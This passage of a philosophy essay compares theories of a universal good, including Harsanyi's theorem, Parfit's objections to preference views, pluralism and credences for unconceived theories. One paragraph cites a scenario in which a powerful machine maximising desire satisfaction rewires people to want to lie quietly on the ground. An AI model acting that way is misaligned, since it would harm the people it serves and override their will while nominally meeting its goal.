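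A defender can also deny that each happy year adds as much value as the last. If the total value of happiness approaches a limit, say the amount that would make up for 10,000 pinpricks, then no amount of happiness will make up for the agony, and the badness of pain can still rise smoothly. But once a civilisation's happiness was close to that limit, a thousand more happy planets would add almost no value, even if nobody on them ever suffered.

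Vinding suggests a less arbitrary place for the line, the point at which sufferers say their experience is so bad that nothing could compensate for it. A person under torture may say this sincerely and, years later, be glad to have survived. Vinding gives priority to the judgement made during the torture, but someone else might trust the later one. Even if every being gave priority to the judgement made in agony, different minds might make that judgement at very different intensities of suffering, and some might never make it. Beings could therefore agree that unbearable suffering comes first and still disagree about which suffering is unbearable.

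## Preference satisfaction

Magnus Vinding would let sufferers decide which suffering nothing can outweigh. Preference utilitarians would let every being decide the value of everything it cares about in the same way. On this view, a pain is bad to the extent that somebody wants it to stop, and a theorem or a friendship is good to the extent that somebody wants it.

As Nakano-Okuno (2011) explains in *Sidgwick and Contemporary Utilitarianism*, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took the good to be pleasure, while the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare took it to be the satisfaction of preferences. Economists made the same change for practical reasons. In 1920 A. C. Pigou still believed that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he needed something he could measure, so he used what people would pay for the things they desired. According to Heathwood (2014) in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, later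 economists stopped referring to states of consciousness and defined welfare as getting what one prefers.

### Hare and Harsanyi

Hare and the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known arguments for the theory. Essays by both appear in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, a 1982 collection edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams.

Hare begins with the word "ought". Someone who says that a landlord ought to evict his tenant is prescribing the same thing for every situation exactly like this one, including those in which the speaker is the tenant. So the speaker must imagine being the tenant, with the tenant's desires instead of his own. Since he might occupy any of the positions, he has to give equal weight to the desires of everyone involved and prescribe whatever satisfies those desires best overall. By "desires" Hare means what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly.

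Hare treats a person's ideals as desires, weighted only by their strength. He therefore accepts that if a Nazi's wish to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering it would cause, it ought to be satisfied. He argues that no actual Nazi had so intense a wish, and that ordinary moral intuitions were not designed for such cases. That defense may be enough for human politics, but a convergent good also has to cover beings nobody has met, and it is harder to be sure that none of them is such a fanatic.

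Harsanyi asks which of two societies a person would choose if she had an equal chance of occupying any position in either. He argues that a rational person would choose the one with the higher average utility, where utility measures how well an outcome satisfies a person's preferences. Unlike Hare, Harsanyi leaves out preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice. He thinks that morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

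### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi also proved a theorem that reaches a sum of utilities from much weaker assumptions about morality. It assumes that:

1. Each individual ranks risky options consistently, as expected utility theory requires. We can then give every outcome a number so that the better of two gambles is the one whose outcomes have the higher average, weighted by their probabilities.
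2. The moral ranking of options is consistent in the same way.
3. If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

It follows that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with an example of dividing fruit between Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. For each of them, a coconut has a utility of 0 and a banana has a utility of 1. In a version with invented figures, Ann finds an apple as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, so her apple has a utility of 0.6. By the same test, Bob's strawberry has a utility of 0.5. On the moral scale, the outcome is worth 0 if both get coconuts, 1 if both get bananas,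 and 0.5 if one gets a banana and the other a coconut, whoever gets the banana.

- Suppose Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. Replacing the apple with a 60% chance of a banana makes no difference to Ann or to Bob, so the outcome is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.
- By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good.
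- The second toss is worth half of 0.3 plus half of 0.25. The first is worth half the value of the apple and strawberry together, because the coconuts add nothing. The apple and strawberry together are therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55.

Someone can resist this by rejecting one of the theorem's assumptions. If Ann and Bob are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine, the theorem implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann. Many people think the toss is fairer, and beings who care about fair chances might agree.

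The theorem also doesn't fix the weights. Here they were equal, but weights of 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob would also satisfy the three assumptions. To justify equal weights, we need a way to tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off.

Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with 0 have a total of about 3.2. The theorem therefore favours the equal outcome, although total well-being is the same in both. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen thought Harsanyi's results had little relevance to social ethics. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem needs a further premise to support utilitarianism, but they think it still matters because it links the right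 attitude towards inequality with the right attitude towards risk.

The theorem assumes nothing about what makes a life go well, so a hedonist could apply it to amounts of pleasure. It supports adding up the good of different individuals, which hedonists also want to do, but it gives no reason to think that the good consists of satisfied preferences.

### Which preferences count

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe is fatal. He strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does, but Parfit never learns of it. If satisfying any preference is good for the person who has it, the recovery made Parfit's life go better. He finds this implausible. He distinguishes theories that count every preference from Success Theory, which counts only preferences about one's own life, and from Preference-Hedonism, which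 counts only preferences about features of one's conscious life.

| What happens, unknown to the person | Any preference | One's own life | One's own experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger recovers | Better | No difference | No difference |
| An exile's child dies in an avalanche | Worse | No difference | No difference |
| An exile's children fail because of how he raised them | Worse | Worse | No difference |
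| Friends deceive someone who wants not to be deceived | Worse | Worse | No difference |

Under the Success Theory, the bad upbringing makes the exile's life worse and the avalanche does not, because he wanted to be a successful parent, which is a preference about his own life. That distinction is clear enough for humans, but an intelligent hive insect might have strong preferences only about its colony, and the theory would then count almost nothing it cared about.

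Counting every preference also creates a problem. Suppose two patients have equally bad toothache and there is only one painkiller. One patient has four friends who want him to have it, and the other has none. If every preference has equal strength, preferences favor the first patient by five to one, even if his friends never hear what happened. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, a reply to Harsanyi, calls this multiple counting, because the friends want him to have a benefit that has already been counted. It concludes that Harsanyi should have used happiness instead.

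Preferences can also rest on mistakes. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Harsanyi would say that Heathwood's manifest preference is to eat the pie, but that his true preference, the one he would have if he knew the facts and reasoned carefully, is not to eat it. Heathwood thinks the theory does not need this distinction. On his view, eating the pie is good in itself but a bad choice because it will frustrate many of his other desires, such as the desire not to feel sick.

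A person's idealised preferences can be too remote from the actual person for satisfying them to benefit him. The philosopher James Griffin might love caviar if he appreciated it fully, but giving him some now would not benefit him. The usual response is to ask what his ideal self would want for his actual self. Since the ideal self might despise the less informed actual self, we have to add that the ideal self wants what is good for the actual one. The theory is then circular, because it uses the idea of a person's good to explain what that good is.

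Full information doesn't guarantee sensible aims either. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could do important work in applied mathematics and still prefers to count. If a preference theorist replies that an ideally rational man would see that counting grass is not worth spending a life on, the theorist is relying on a standard of worth that doesn't come from anybody's preferences.

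### Minds that want but do not feel

A clear advantage of the theory as a convergent good is that it favours no species' tastes. Humans may want friends, vultures may want carrion, and a distant civilisation may want the longest possible list of prime numbers. Each want counts according to its strength. Harsanyi's assumptions are also fairly abstract. A being that had never loved anyone could understand probability, and might see why an option is an improvement if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

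We can also learn about preferences without knowing what it is like to be the creature that has them. In one of Harsanyi's examples, a man pays $5 for a lottery ticket that gives him one chance in 1,000 of winning $1,000. Harsanyi infers from this choice that the man values winning at least 1,000 times as much as he minds losing the $5, even though the prize is only 200 times the price of the ticket. We could make the same inference about a being that felt nothing.

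Conscious beings that can see, think and act but have no pleasant or unpleasant feelings would be a problem for hedonism. Chalmers calls them philosophical Vulcans in *Sentience and Moral Status*, though the Vulcans in *Star Trek* do have emotions and control them. Nobody is known to be a philosophical Vulcan. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who can't feel physical pain and feels little or no fear or sadness, comes close to having no unpleasant feelings, but she has plenty of pleasant ones.

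Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. He supports this by considering humans whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is strange that removing the last trace of feeling should make such a large difference to how much someone matters. If they matter only a little, people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wide one, which he finds obviously false.

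Some philosophers reply that beings without feelings can't really want anything. Chalmers answers that a Vulcan might have the goal of advancing science, think it important and work towards it, which is how desires normally operate. He also cites neuroscientists who distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and argue that each can occur without the other.

A hedonist can still care what happens to Vulcans. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, leans towards the view that nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad in itself, but adds that this may be a misfortune for the Vulcan and that we would have strong reasons to give it feelings if we could. But a Vulcan might not want feelings, just as John Wentworth would not press the button that gave him companionate love. A preference theorist can respect the Vulcan's refusal, whereas a hedonist would have to regard it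 as a mistake.

Chalmers's case shows at most that something besides pleasure matters, so his judgement about it doesn't by itself support the preference view. He tentatively holds that consciousness is enough for a being to matter for its own sake. To test the preference view, we would need to consider a Vulcan that sees and thinks but has no goals. If killing it also seems monstrous, satisfied preferences don't explain that judgement.

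It is also unclear how far the theory applies to beings without consciousness. Chalmers would save one conscious human before five zombies, beings that resemble humans but have no experience. He is unsure whether to save a conscious chicken or a planet of zombies. Mogensen, in *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, argues that satisfying a desire could benefit a being with no consciousness only under quite restrictive conditions. A reader objected that he makes desire depend on affect, or feeling in a broad sense, and so misses much of what people recognise as their own desires. Some restriction seems necessary to exclude a chess program's "desire" to win, so beings who agreed to satisfy all preferences would still have to agree on what counts as a preference.

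### Ten to two, or one to two

Suppose one agent values outcome A at 10 and outcome B at 0, and two others value A at 0 and B at 1.

| Method | A | B | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the raw figures | 10 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | A |
| Scale each agent's range to 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | B |

Adding the agents' raw figures makes sense only if the figures are in the same unit. If they come from choices between gambles, each agent's unit is arbitrary, as it was for Peter's and Paul's pleasures.

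Scaling gives everyone an equal say without needing a common unit. But it treats an agent whose dearest hope is at stake like one with a mild whim, if there is any fact about whose preference is stronger. It also makes the result depend on which other outcomes are included. Suppose we add an outcome C, which the first agent values at 0 and the others at 4. The others' ranges are now four times as wide, so B is worth only 0.25 to each of them. The scaled totals become 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 2 for C. If C then proves impossible, A beats B if we keep C in the range, but B beats A if we remove it. To apply the method to a whole universe, its beings would have to agree on which outcomes to include, and perhaps on whether a mind that copies itself gets a second say.

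Harsanyi thought people could compare preferences by imagining themselves in one another's place. This relied on his view that, once we allow for differences in taste, education and so on, it is reasonable to assume that two people react to things in much the same way. He called this the similarity postulate and compared it to assuming that other people are conscious, which nobody can prove either.

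That is a sensible assumption about two humans, who have the same kind of brain, but it helps little with a human and a hive, or a human and a Vulcan. With hedonism, there may at least be a fact about how intense two creatures' pleasures are, even if nobody can discover it. A Vulcan's preferences have no felt intensity. We can find out what a Vulcan would give up to advance science, but this only compares its preferences with each other, not with ours. So the theory can include minds that feel nothing, but it is harder to determine how much their preferences count.

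Harsanyi noted that impartial people would agree on a social ranking only if they agreed on the facts about everyone's utility and on how to convert one person's utility into another's. Two perfectly impartial civilisations that accepted his theorem could therefore still choose different futures if they disagreed on either.

### Preferences made to order

If satisfied preferences are good, one can create more good by changing what people want. In Parfit's example, someone injects you with an addictive drug. You then wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and you always get one. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If we add up all your satisfied desires, the addiction has greatly improved your life, although you never wanted it and will always regret it.

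Parfit's answer is to count only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. You would prefer a life without the addiction, so the addiction doesn't benefit you. This works as long as nobody tampers with the global preferences too. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) suggest in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that a very powerful machine told to maximise the satisfaction of human desires might find it easier to rewire people than to build a utopia. It could make them want above all to lie quietly on the ground. This would also remove conflicts between people whose desires can't all be satisfied.

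A preference theorist can object to rewiring existing people because they would hate it, but this objection doesn't apply to creating new minds. An engineer could fill a galaxy with minds whose only wish, even on reflection and when considering their lives as a whole, was for stars to exist. Each mind would be satisfied throughout its life, and creating them would override nobody's wishes.

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige denies that creating a preference and then satisfying it achieves anything. In his best-known example, we give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House to be red, and then we paint the tree red. Fehige thinks we have done her no good. On his view, a satisfied preference is no better than no preference, and only frustrated preferences affect the value of an outcome. A new mind with ten satisfied preferences and one frustrated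 one, all equally strong, would therefore score −1, rather than the 9 it would score if satisfied preferences also counted.

Fehige's view gives us no reason to create the galaxy of satisfied stargazers, but like negative utilitarianism, it implies that no world could be better than an empty one and that a wonderful life with a single disappointment would be better left uncreated. It does provide a stronger objection to destroying the world, because killing people who want to live frustrates their preferences even if they feel nothing. That objection might still be outweighed by all the frustrated preferences that later generations would otherwise have.

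Hardship can also shape preferences without anyone intending it. A girl who grows up where only boys go to school may stop wanting to read. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. If we count her preferences as they are, she loses nothing by being kept out of school. Idealising them may help, since she might want to read if she knew what reading was like, but her upbringing may have affected what she would want even then. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, the political theorist Álvaro de Vita argues against Harsanyi that we need a basis for comparing people's well-being that doesn't depend on their own attitudes.

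Other species make the difficulty worse. A worker in an intelligent hive may be content never to have offspring, and natural selection shaped that attitude just as poverty shaped the girl's. To defend the claim that the girl's preference is distorted and the worker's is natural, we would need some account of what is good for each of them apart from what they want.

### Is it a rival to hedonism?

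Heathwood proposes that an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants to be having it, at that moment and for its own sake. On this view, a hot bath is pleasant because the bather wants the feeling to continue. Parfit similarly finds no quality common to the pleasures of quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and thinks they share a relation to desire.

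If this is right, hedonism is a restricted preference theory that counts only preferences about one's present experience. Dai's first and third candidates would then differ only in which preferences they count. The difference would still have large effects. Someone in the experience machine who wants real friends has a frustrated preference, even if every moment feels just as she would like. Parfit mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. His preference concerned his own experience, so Parfit's Preference-Hedonism counts it, even though hardly anyone would call the torment pleasant.

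Heathwood's proposal also implies that a Vulcan that wanted to keep seeing a certain blue as an end in itself would be enjoying the colour, and so would not be a true Vulcan. True Vulcans could have preferences only about other things, such as the progress of science.

If pleasure is instead a distinctive feeling, a mind might have it without caring about it. Heathwood doubts that the feeling would benefit such a mind. Timothy Sprigge would have said that no such mind could exist, because pleasure by its nature tends to make a mind keep it. If he was wrong, hedonists have to explain why we should fill a galaxy with a feeling even if none of the minds that have it care about it.

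### What the preferences are for

If every intelligent species eventually came to want the universe to contain as many spiral towers as possible, preference utilitarianism would imply that they should build towers. If they all came to want knowledge instead, it would imply that they should acquire knowledge. But if they asked whether towers were worth wanting, the only answer available under the theory would be that they want them. The theory explains how to weigh ends against each other, but not which ends are worth having. This seems to be the best reason for ranking it low, since a convergent good is supposed to consist of what those beings would come to recognise as worth having.

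On the Success Theory, as Parfit describes it, being deceived is bad for someone because she doesn't want to be deceived. Most people would reverse this explanation and say that she doesn't want to be deceived because it is bad.

Satisfying others' preferences also can't be everyone's only aim. If two beings each wanted only that the other's preferences be satisfied, neither would have a preference for the other to satisfy. If u and v stand for how well the two are doing, we know only that u = v, which is true of any two equal numbers. So somebody must want something for another reason before preference utilitarianism can recommend anything.

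The case for preference satisfaction depends heavily on whether there are moral facts, as Peter Singer's change of mind shows. In *Practical Ethics* (1979) he defended preference utilitarianism with an argument close to Hare's. Hare denied that moral judgements describe facts, so he had little to appeal to apart from what people want when they think clearly. Singer later came to believe, partly under Parfit's influence, that there are objective truths about what we have reason to do, which means that people can want things nobody has reason to want. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), the book in which he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended impartial benevolence, he accepted hedonism instead. Anyone who supposes that intelligent beings converge on moral facts has already accepted most of what led Singer to abandon preference utilitarianism, but would need further arguments to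 reach hedonism.

A defender of preference utilitarianism could reply that hedonism doesn't settle whether to pursue towers or knowledge either. Hedonists think beings should pursue whatever they enjoy, and preference utilitarians think they should pursue whatever they want. In both theories one thing is good, and its sources vary from mind to mind. This answers only part of the objection, because the hedonist can say that pleasure would be worth having even if people were indifferent to it beforehand, and the preference theorist can't say this about towers.

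The defender can also accept that preference utilitarianism must not be anyone's only aim. On the second of Dai's six alternatives, beings share some moral values and keep many idiosyncratic ones. The idiosyncratic values could supply the ends, and the shared ones could require each being to take account of everyone else's ends. The preferences would then be for different things, so it would be a mistake to ask what they are all for. An account of universal good that favored the tower builders over the scientists, or the reverse, would seem to reflect the favored group's taste.

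This is a good answer unless most beings come to want the same things. It also needs to give a tower builder some reason to care about the scientists. Harsanyi held that rational argument alone can't supply one, and that it can show people how to serve everyone's interests only if they already want to. Michael Smith later proposed, more hopefully, that any ideal agent would want to help others have and use their rational capacities. If he is right, beings could discover that they should respect one another's aims, rather than merely bargain to do so. But an agent who wants others to be able to choose need not want them to get whatever they choose, so Smith's proposal would support only part of the preference view.

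## Plural goods and the options nobody has thought of

Hedonists, preference utilitarians and people with suffering-focused views each think that a single kind of thing determines how good a life is. Pluralists think that several kinds do. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates ends up recommending a life that mixes pleasure with knowledge, and later pluralists have added virtue, friendship, achievement and beauty. Wei Dai's ranking leaves pluralism out. Pluralism needs its own share of credence, because the idea is more than two thousand years old and so doesn't belong in the share he kept for something nobody has thought of yet.

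### Worlds that differ in one respect

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross argued for pluralism in *The Right and the Good* (1930) by comparing imaginary universes. He first imagined two universes with equal pleasure, one where people were virtuous and one where they were vicious, and thought everyone would call the first better. He then imagined two universes with equal pleasure and equal virtue, but where people in one understood the laws of nature far more deeply, and thought that one was obviously better. His final list of goods was virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure to those who deserve it.

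Each comparison changes one condition and keeps the others fixed, but readers may find it hard to imagine the others staying fixed. In ordinary life virtuous neighbours are pleasant to live with and knowledge helps cure diseases, so someone may prefer Ross's better universes out of habit. Preferring them also requires giving up nothing, which was the problem with Rowland's question about Boris. A harder test would give the wiser universe slightly less pleasure, say 99 units instead of 100. Anyone who still prefers it gives knowledge some weight. Ross thought that virtue was worth more than any amount of pleasure, which far fewer readers would accept.

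His question also assumes that one universe can be better than another without being better *for* someone or better *as* something. Judith Jarvis Thomson denied this. In her view, a toaster can be good as a toaster and a walk can be good for your health, but nothing is just plain good. Tucker (2017), in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, agrees that there is no useful property shared by everything that is good in some respect. Everything would have that property, because even a thing that was good in no other way would be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good. But he argues that G. E. Moore's ethics needs only a narrower notion, the value a thing has because of its own nature. Ross's comparisons need the same notion.

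Even a complete list of goods would not be enough to rank universes if Moore is right that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. He thought, for example, that although a crime and the criminal's pain are both bad, the pain could make the situation as a whole better than if the crime had gone unpunished. If the crime were worth −10 and the pain −4, the two together might be worth −8 rather than their sum, −14. A species that never evolved a wish for revenge might simply add the two, and see only one more creature in pain. So some of the extra value that people find in wholes may be parochial, like the value they place on love.

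Pluralists also have to weigh the goods on their list against each other. Heathwood asks whether the knowledge someone gains from a newspaper article could be worth exactly as much to her as the freedom she gains from higher speed limits, and reports that some philosophers doubt there is any fact about this. Suppose one future contains 60 units of pleasure and 40 of knowledge, and another contains 90 of pleasure and 20 of knowledge. If the units count equally, the second is better by 110 to 100. If knowledge counts double, the first is better by 140 to 130. Two civilisations could therefore agree on which things are good and still disagree about which future to build.

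### What philosophers say about well-being

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers which theory of well-being they accepted or leaned towards. About 970 of them answered.

| Theory of well-being | Accept or lean towards | Chose only this |
|---|---|---|
| Objective list | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Desire satisfaction | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Hedonism or experientialism | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Other | 20.1% | |

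According to an objective list theory, certain things are good for a person whatever her tastes. The list could have only one item, but philosophers usually propose lists with several.

Objective lists have about four times as much support as Dai's favourite, but turning these percentages directly into credences about a convergent good would be a mistake. Most participants saw the question only if they volunteered to answer extra ones, and the organisers did not claim that philosophers' opinions are a guide to the truth. All the respondents were human, and about 80% described their training or outlook as analytic, so they had read many of the same books.

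The survey asked what is good for a person, but pluralism may be more plausible as an account of what is good, period. Heathwood imagines a man who finds the highest intellectual activity hollow and is much happier doing carpentry and playing softball. It is hard to believe that forcing himself to study organic chemistry would make his life better for him, and nobody who wanted to reward him would pay for the course. Heathwood points out that such objections apply only to theories of welfare. It could still be a good thing that the universe contains people who understand chemistry, even if some of them get nothing out of it.

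### Knowledge, achievement and beauty

Of the goods that pluralists usually list, knowledge seems the least specific to humans. Any intelligent being needs true beliefs to get what it wants, and mathematicians in distant galaxies would be studying the same prime numbers. But selection would favour curiosity whether or not knowledge was good for its own sake, because a species that was curious for no further reason would learn many things that later proved useful. The human love of learning is therefore no better evidence of intrinsic value than the human devotion to love. Knowledge is still the stronger candidate because it deserves a higher initial credence. It is hard to imagine an intelligent species with no interest in finding things out, whereas love is one of many attachments that a species might have had.

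It is less clear which knowledge would count. Ross thought knowing general principles was worth more than knowing isolated facts, which would explain why someone gains little by knowing the number of blades of grass in a park. But a being with a perfect memory might see no reason to prefer a law to the long list of facts the law summarises.

Achievement is harder to separate from the abilities of a particular species. Reaching a summit is an achievement for a climber but not for an eagle, and a machine might take a second to find a proof that took a mathematician ten years. A pluralist could define achievement as success at something difficult for the one who does it. But a civilisation could then produce more achievement by making its members less able, which doesn't seem like an improvement. If difficulty doesn't count, the value of an achievement has to come from whatever it produces,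 which will be another good on the list.

Beauty looks even more parochial. In the same survey, 43.5% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that aesthetic value is objective, and 40.6% towards the view that it is subjective. The elegance of a mathematical proof may be an exception, since appreciating it doesn't require sight or hearing. But humans may admire short proofs because they can't hold much in memory.

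Some things people value for their own sake depend even more obviously on local history. Philosophers have cited Abraham Lincoln's pen and a dress that belonged to Lady Diana. Tucker rejects these examples and agrees with Moore that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own features. An identical pen that nobody famous had used would then have the same intrinsic value, and an alien could judge that value without knowing any American history. This view removes souvenirs from the list without appealing to evolution, but it doesn't remove love, because the affection between two people is a feature of their situation.

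Perfectionism, as Heathwood describes it, is an attempt to explain why a list of goods contains the items it does. On this view, what is good for us is to develop the features that are essential to human beings or distinctive of them. On one reading of Aristotle, the best human life is one of contemplation because the capacity for contemplation is central to human nature. An intelligent hive would have a different nature and so a different list. Hives and humans could both accept the rule "develop your own nature" but would agree on little that follows from it, and the rule would give a species that is cruel by nature a reason to develop its cruelty.

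Knowledge is therefore a better candidate than love, and achievement and beauty are doubtful. But "pluralism" covers many different views. Ten possible goods can be combined into 2^10 − 10 − 1 = 1,013 lists of two or more, and the goods on each list can be weighted in different ways. A reader may therefore think it fairly likely that the good is plural, while thinking it very unlikely that any particular list is correct.

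### Stanford's argument from the history of science

In 1868 Charles Darwin suggested that every part of an animal's body throws off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass its characteristics on to its young. He did not consider that parent and offspring might resemble each other because both had developed from the same inherited material. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, treats this as one case of scientists' repeated failure to think of theories that fitted the evidence they already had and that later scientists accepted. Today's scientists are probably overlooking such theories too.

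An older argument, the pessimistic induction, starts from the theories themselves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains it, many past theories made successful predictions but turned out to be false, so we should expect the same of current ones. Magnus (2009) thinks Kyle Stanford's version goes deeper because it explains why science falls short when it does.

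Either argument is harder to make about ethics. We know that Darwin missed something because later experiments supported a theory he had not considered, but no experiment has refuted Epicurus. Hedonism still has able defenders after 2,300 years, as do most of its old rivals, so we have no agreed record of failed theories of the good from which to predict the next failure.

A weaker argument does carry over. Philosophers have often failed to think of accounts that later philosophers took seriously, even though the considerations in their favour were already available. Negative utilitarianism got its name only in 1958, and Christoph Fehige's view that a satisfied preference is no better than no preference is more recent. Neither depended on a discovery that Epicurus could not have made. This is good evidence that there are more accounts to come, but not that one of them is right, because we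 can't tell whether the later accounts were better than the earlier ones.

Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance that a rival has gone unnoticed also depends on social and historical facts, such as how a scientific community is organised and how much time has passed. If thousands of people have spent a century trying and failing to replace a theory, that is some evidence that it has no rival. Fewer people have worked on moral philosophy and, by some reckonings, for less time. Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that many people had studied nonreligious ethics systematically only since about 1960.

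Critics of Stanford have objected that a community may think of options that its individual members miss, and Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, finds the replies to this objection inadequate. The objection is weaker for a convergent good, because moral philosophers all belong to one species and may all miss the same option, however many of them there are.

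If a convergent good exists, so that beings of every kind would eventually reach the same account of it, then it can't be permanently beyond humans, and they may already have come close to it. But "eventually" could mean after a million years of reflection. The good could also be a quality of experience that humans never have, even if other minds enjoy it every day. Humans might then know as little about it as a machine without feelings would know about pleasure, and more philosophy would not help unless they first became able to feel it.

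### Williams on unnoticed catastrophes

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably doing something terrible on a large scale without knowing it, because nearly every other society has. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. It would be remarkable if the present generation were the first to get everything right. Williams expects the parents of the first such generation to have got nearly everything right, and our parents did not.

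He adds that there are a great many ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95% confident of each of 15 independent claims, such as that the way we treat prisoners is not a catastrophe. The chance that all of them are true is

0.95^15 ≈ 0.46,

so it is more likely than not that we are wrong about at least one. Williams thinks this estimate is conservative, partly because some of the possible mistakes exclude each other. For example, we can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded one another, the chance that we were making one would be 15 × 5% = 75%, compared with 54% if they are independent. But mistakes can also go together. If one bad habit of thought would lead to all 15 and nothing else would lead to any of them, the chance is only 5%.

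People with the right account of the good could still make most of the mistakes Williams has in mind. Roman slavery caused enormous suffering and denied the slaves almost everything they wanted, so a hedonist or a preference utilitarian who counted the slaves could have condemned it. The Romans were wrong about whose good mattered. Some of Williams's own examples, such as killing pigs and aborting fetuses, also concern who counts. The history of moral blind spots is therefore better evidence that we are overlooking some beings than that we are mistaken about what is good for them.

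Williams does allow for mistakes about issues nobody has raised. For example, he suggests that each human brain may contain a second conscious mind, confined to one hemisphere and taking orders from the other. The United States would then have about 300 million slaves whose boredom and frustration nobody had tried to relieve. Even this would not require a new theory of the good, because Bentham's already counts boredom and frustration as bad.

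### The catch-all

If exactly one of several hypotheses is true, a person's credences in them must add up to 1. Someone who can't list all the hypotheses can add a catch-all, "none of the above", and give it whatever credence is left. For example, a reader who assumes there is a convergent good might give 0.30 to hedonism, 0.15 to suffering-focused views, 0.05 to preference utilitarianism and 0.10 to pluralism, which leaves 0.40 for the catch-all. These figures are illustrative and are not a guess at Dai's.

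The catch-all causes trouble as soon as evidence arrives. Suppose explorers discover an alien civilisation and find that it is devoted to pleasant experience. The reader thinks the probability of this discovery was 0.6 if hedonism is correct and 0.3 if any of the other named views is. Let q be its probability if the catch-all is correct. By Bayes' rule, the reader's credence in hedonism becomes

(0.6 × 0.30) / (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.30 + q × 0.40) = 0.18 / (0.27 + 0.4q).

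The probability of hedonism rises from 30% to 58% if q is 0.1, but falls to 29% if q is 0.9. The reader has no way to estimate q, because an account that nobody has described makes no predictions. But the reader can still compare the named views: hedonism started out as likely as its three named rivals combined, and after the discovery it is twice as likely as they are, whatever the value of q.

The size of the catch-all also depends on how broadly the named views are defined. If a future philosopher works out a new theory of what pleasure is, it might count as a version of hedonism or as something nobody had thought of. Dai's phrase "something like" leaves this open. A reader who uses "hedonism" for every view on which only experience matters will leave less for the catch-all than a reader who uses it only for the simple theory of intensity and duration.

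In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson raise a more basic doubt about the catch-all, "none of the above." It is what remains when we take the known possibilities away from the complete set, and it is hard to see how someone who can't describe some of the possibilities could have that set in mind. They accept that people can have credences in vague propositions, but they don't think rationality obviously requires everyone to have a catch-all.

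Their doubt is less serious for a convergent good, because its definition describes the missing answer indirectly, as whatever very different beings would agree on. The reader can believe that they would agree on something that is not on the list, just as a detective can believe that the thief is somebody she has never heard of.

That makes the catch-all intelligible but doesn't supply a number. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whose model Steele and Stefánsson mention, base the figure on how often a person has overlooked things in the past. A doctor could count the patients whose illness turned out to be one she had not considered, but nobody can count how often the true account of the good was missing from the list. So a catch-all of 0.25 or 0.60 would be about as easy to defend as one of 0.40.

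### When a new theory arrives

Suppose somebody proposes a new account of the good, and the reader moves 0.10 from the catch-all to it. The reader's credence that there is a convergent good at all is 0.3, so their credence that there is one *and* that the new account describes it correctly is 0.10 × 0.3, or 0.03.

| Candidate | Before | After | After, multiplied by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
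| Suffering-focused views | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Preference utilitarianism | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Pluralism | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| The new theory | | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Catch-all | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| No convergent good | | | 0.700 |

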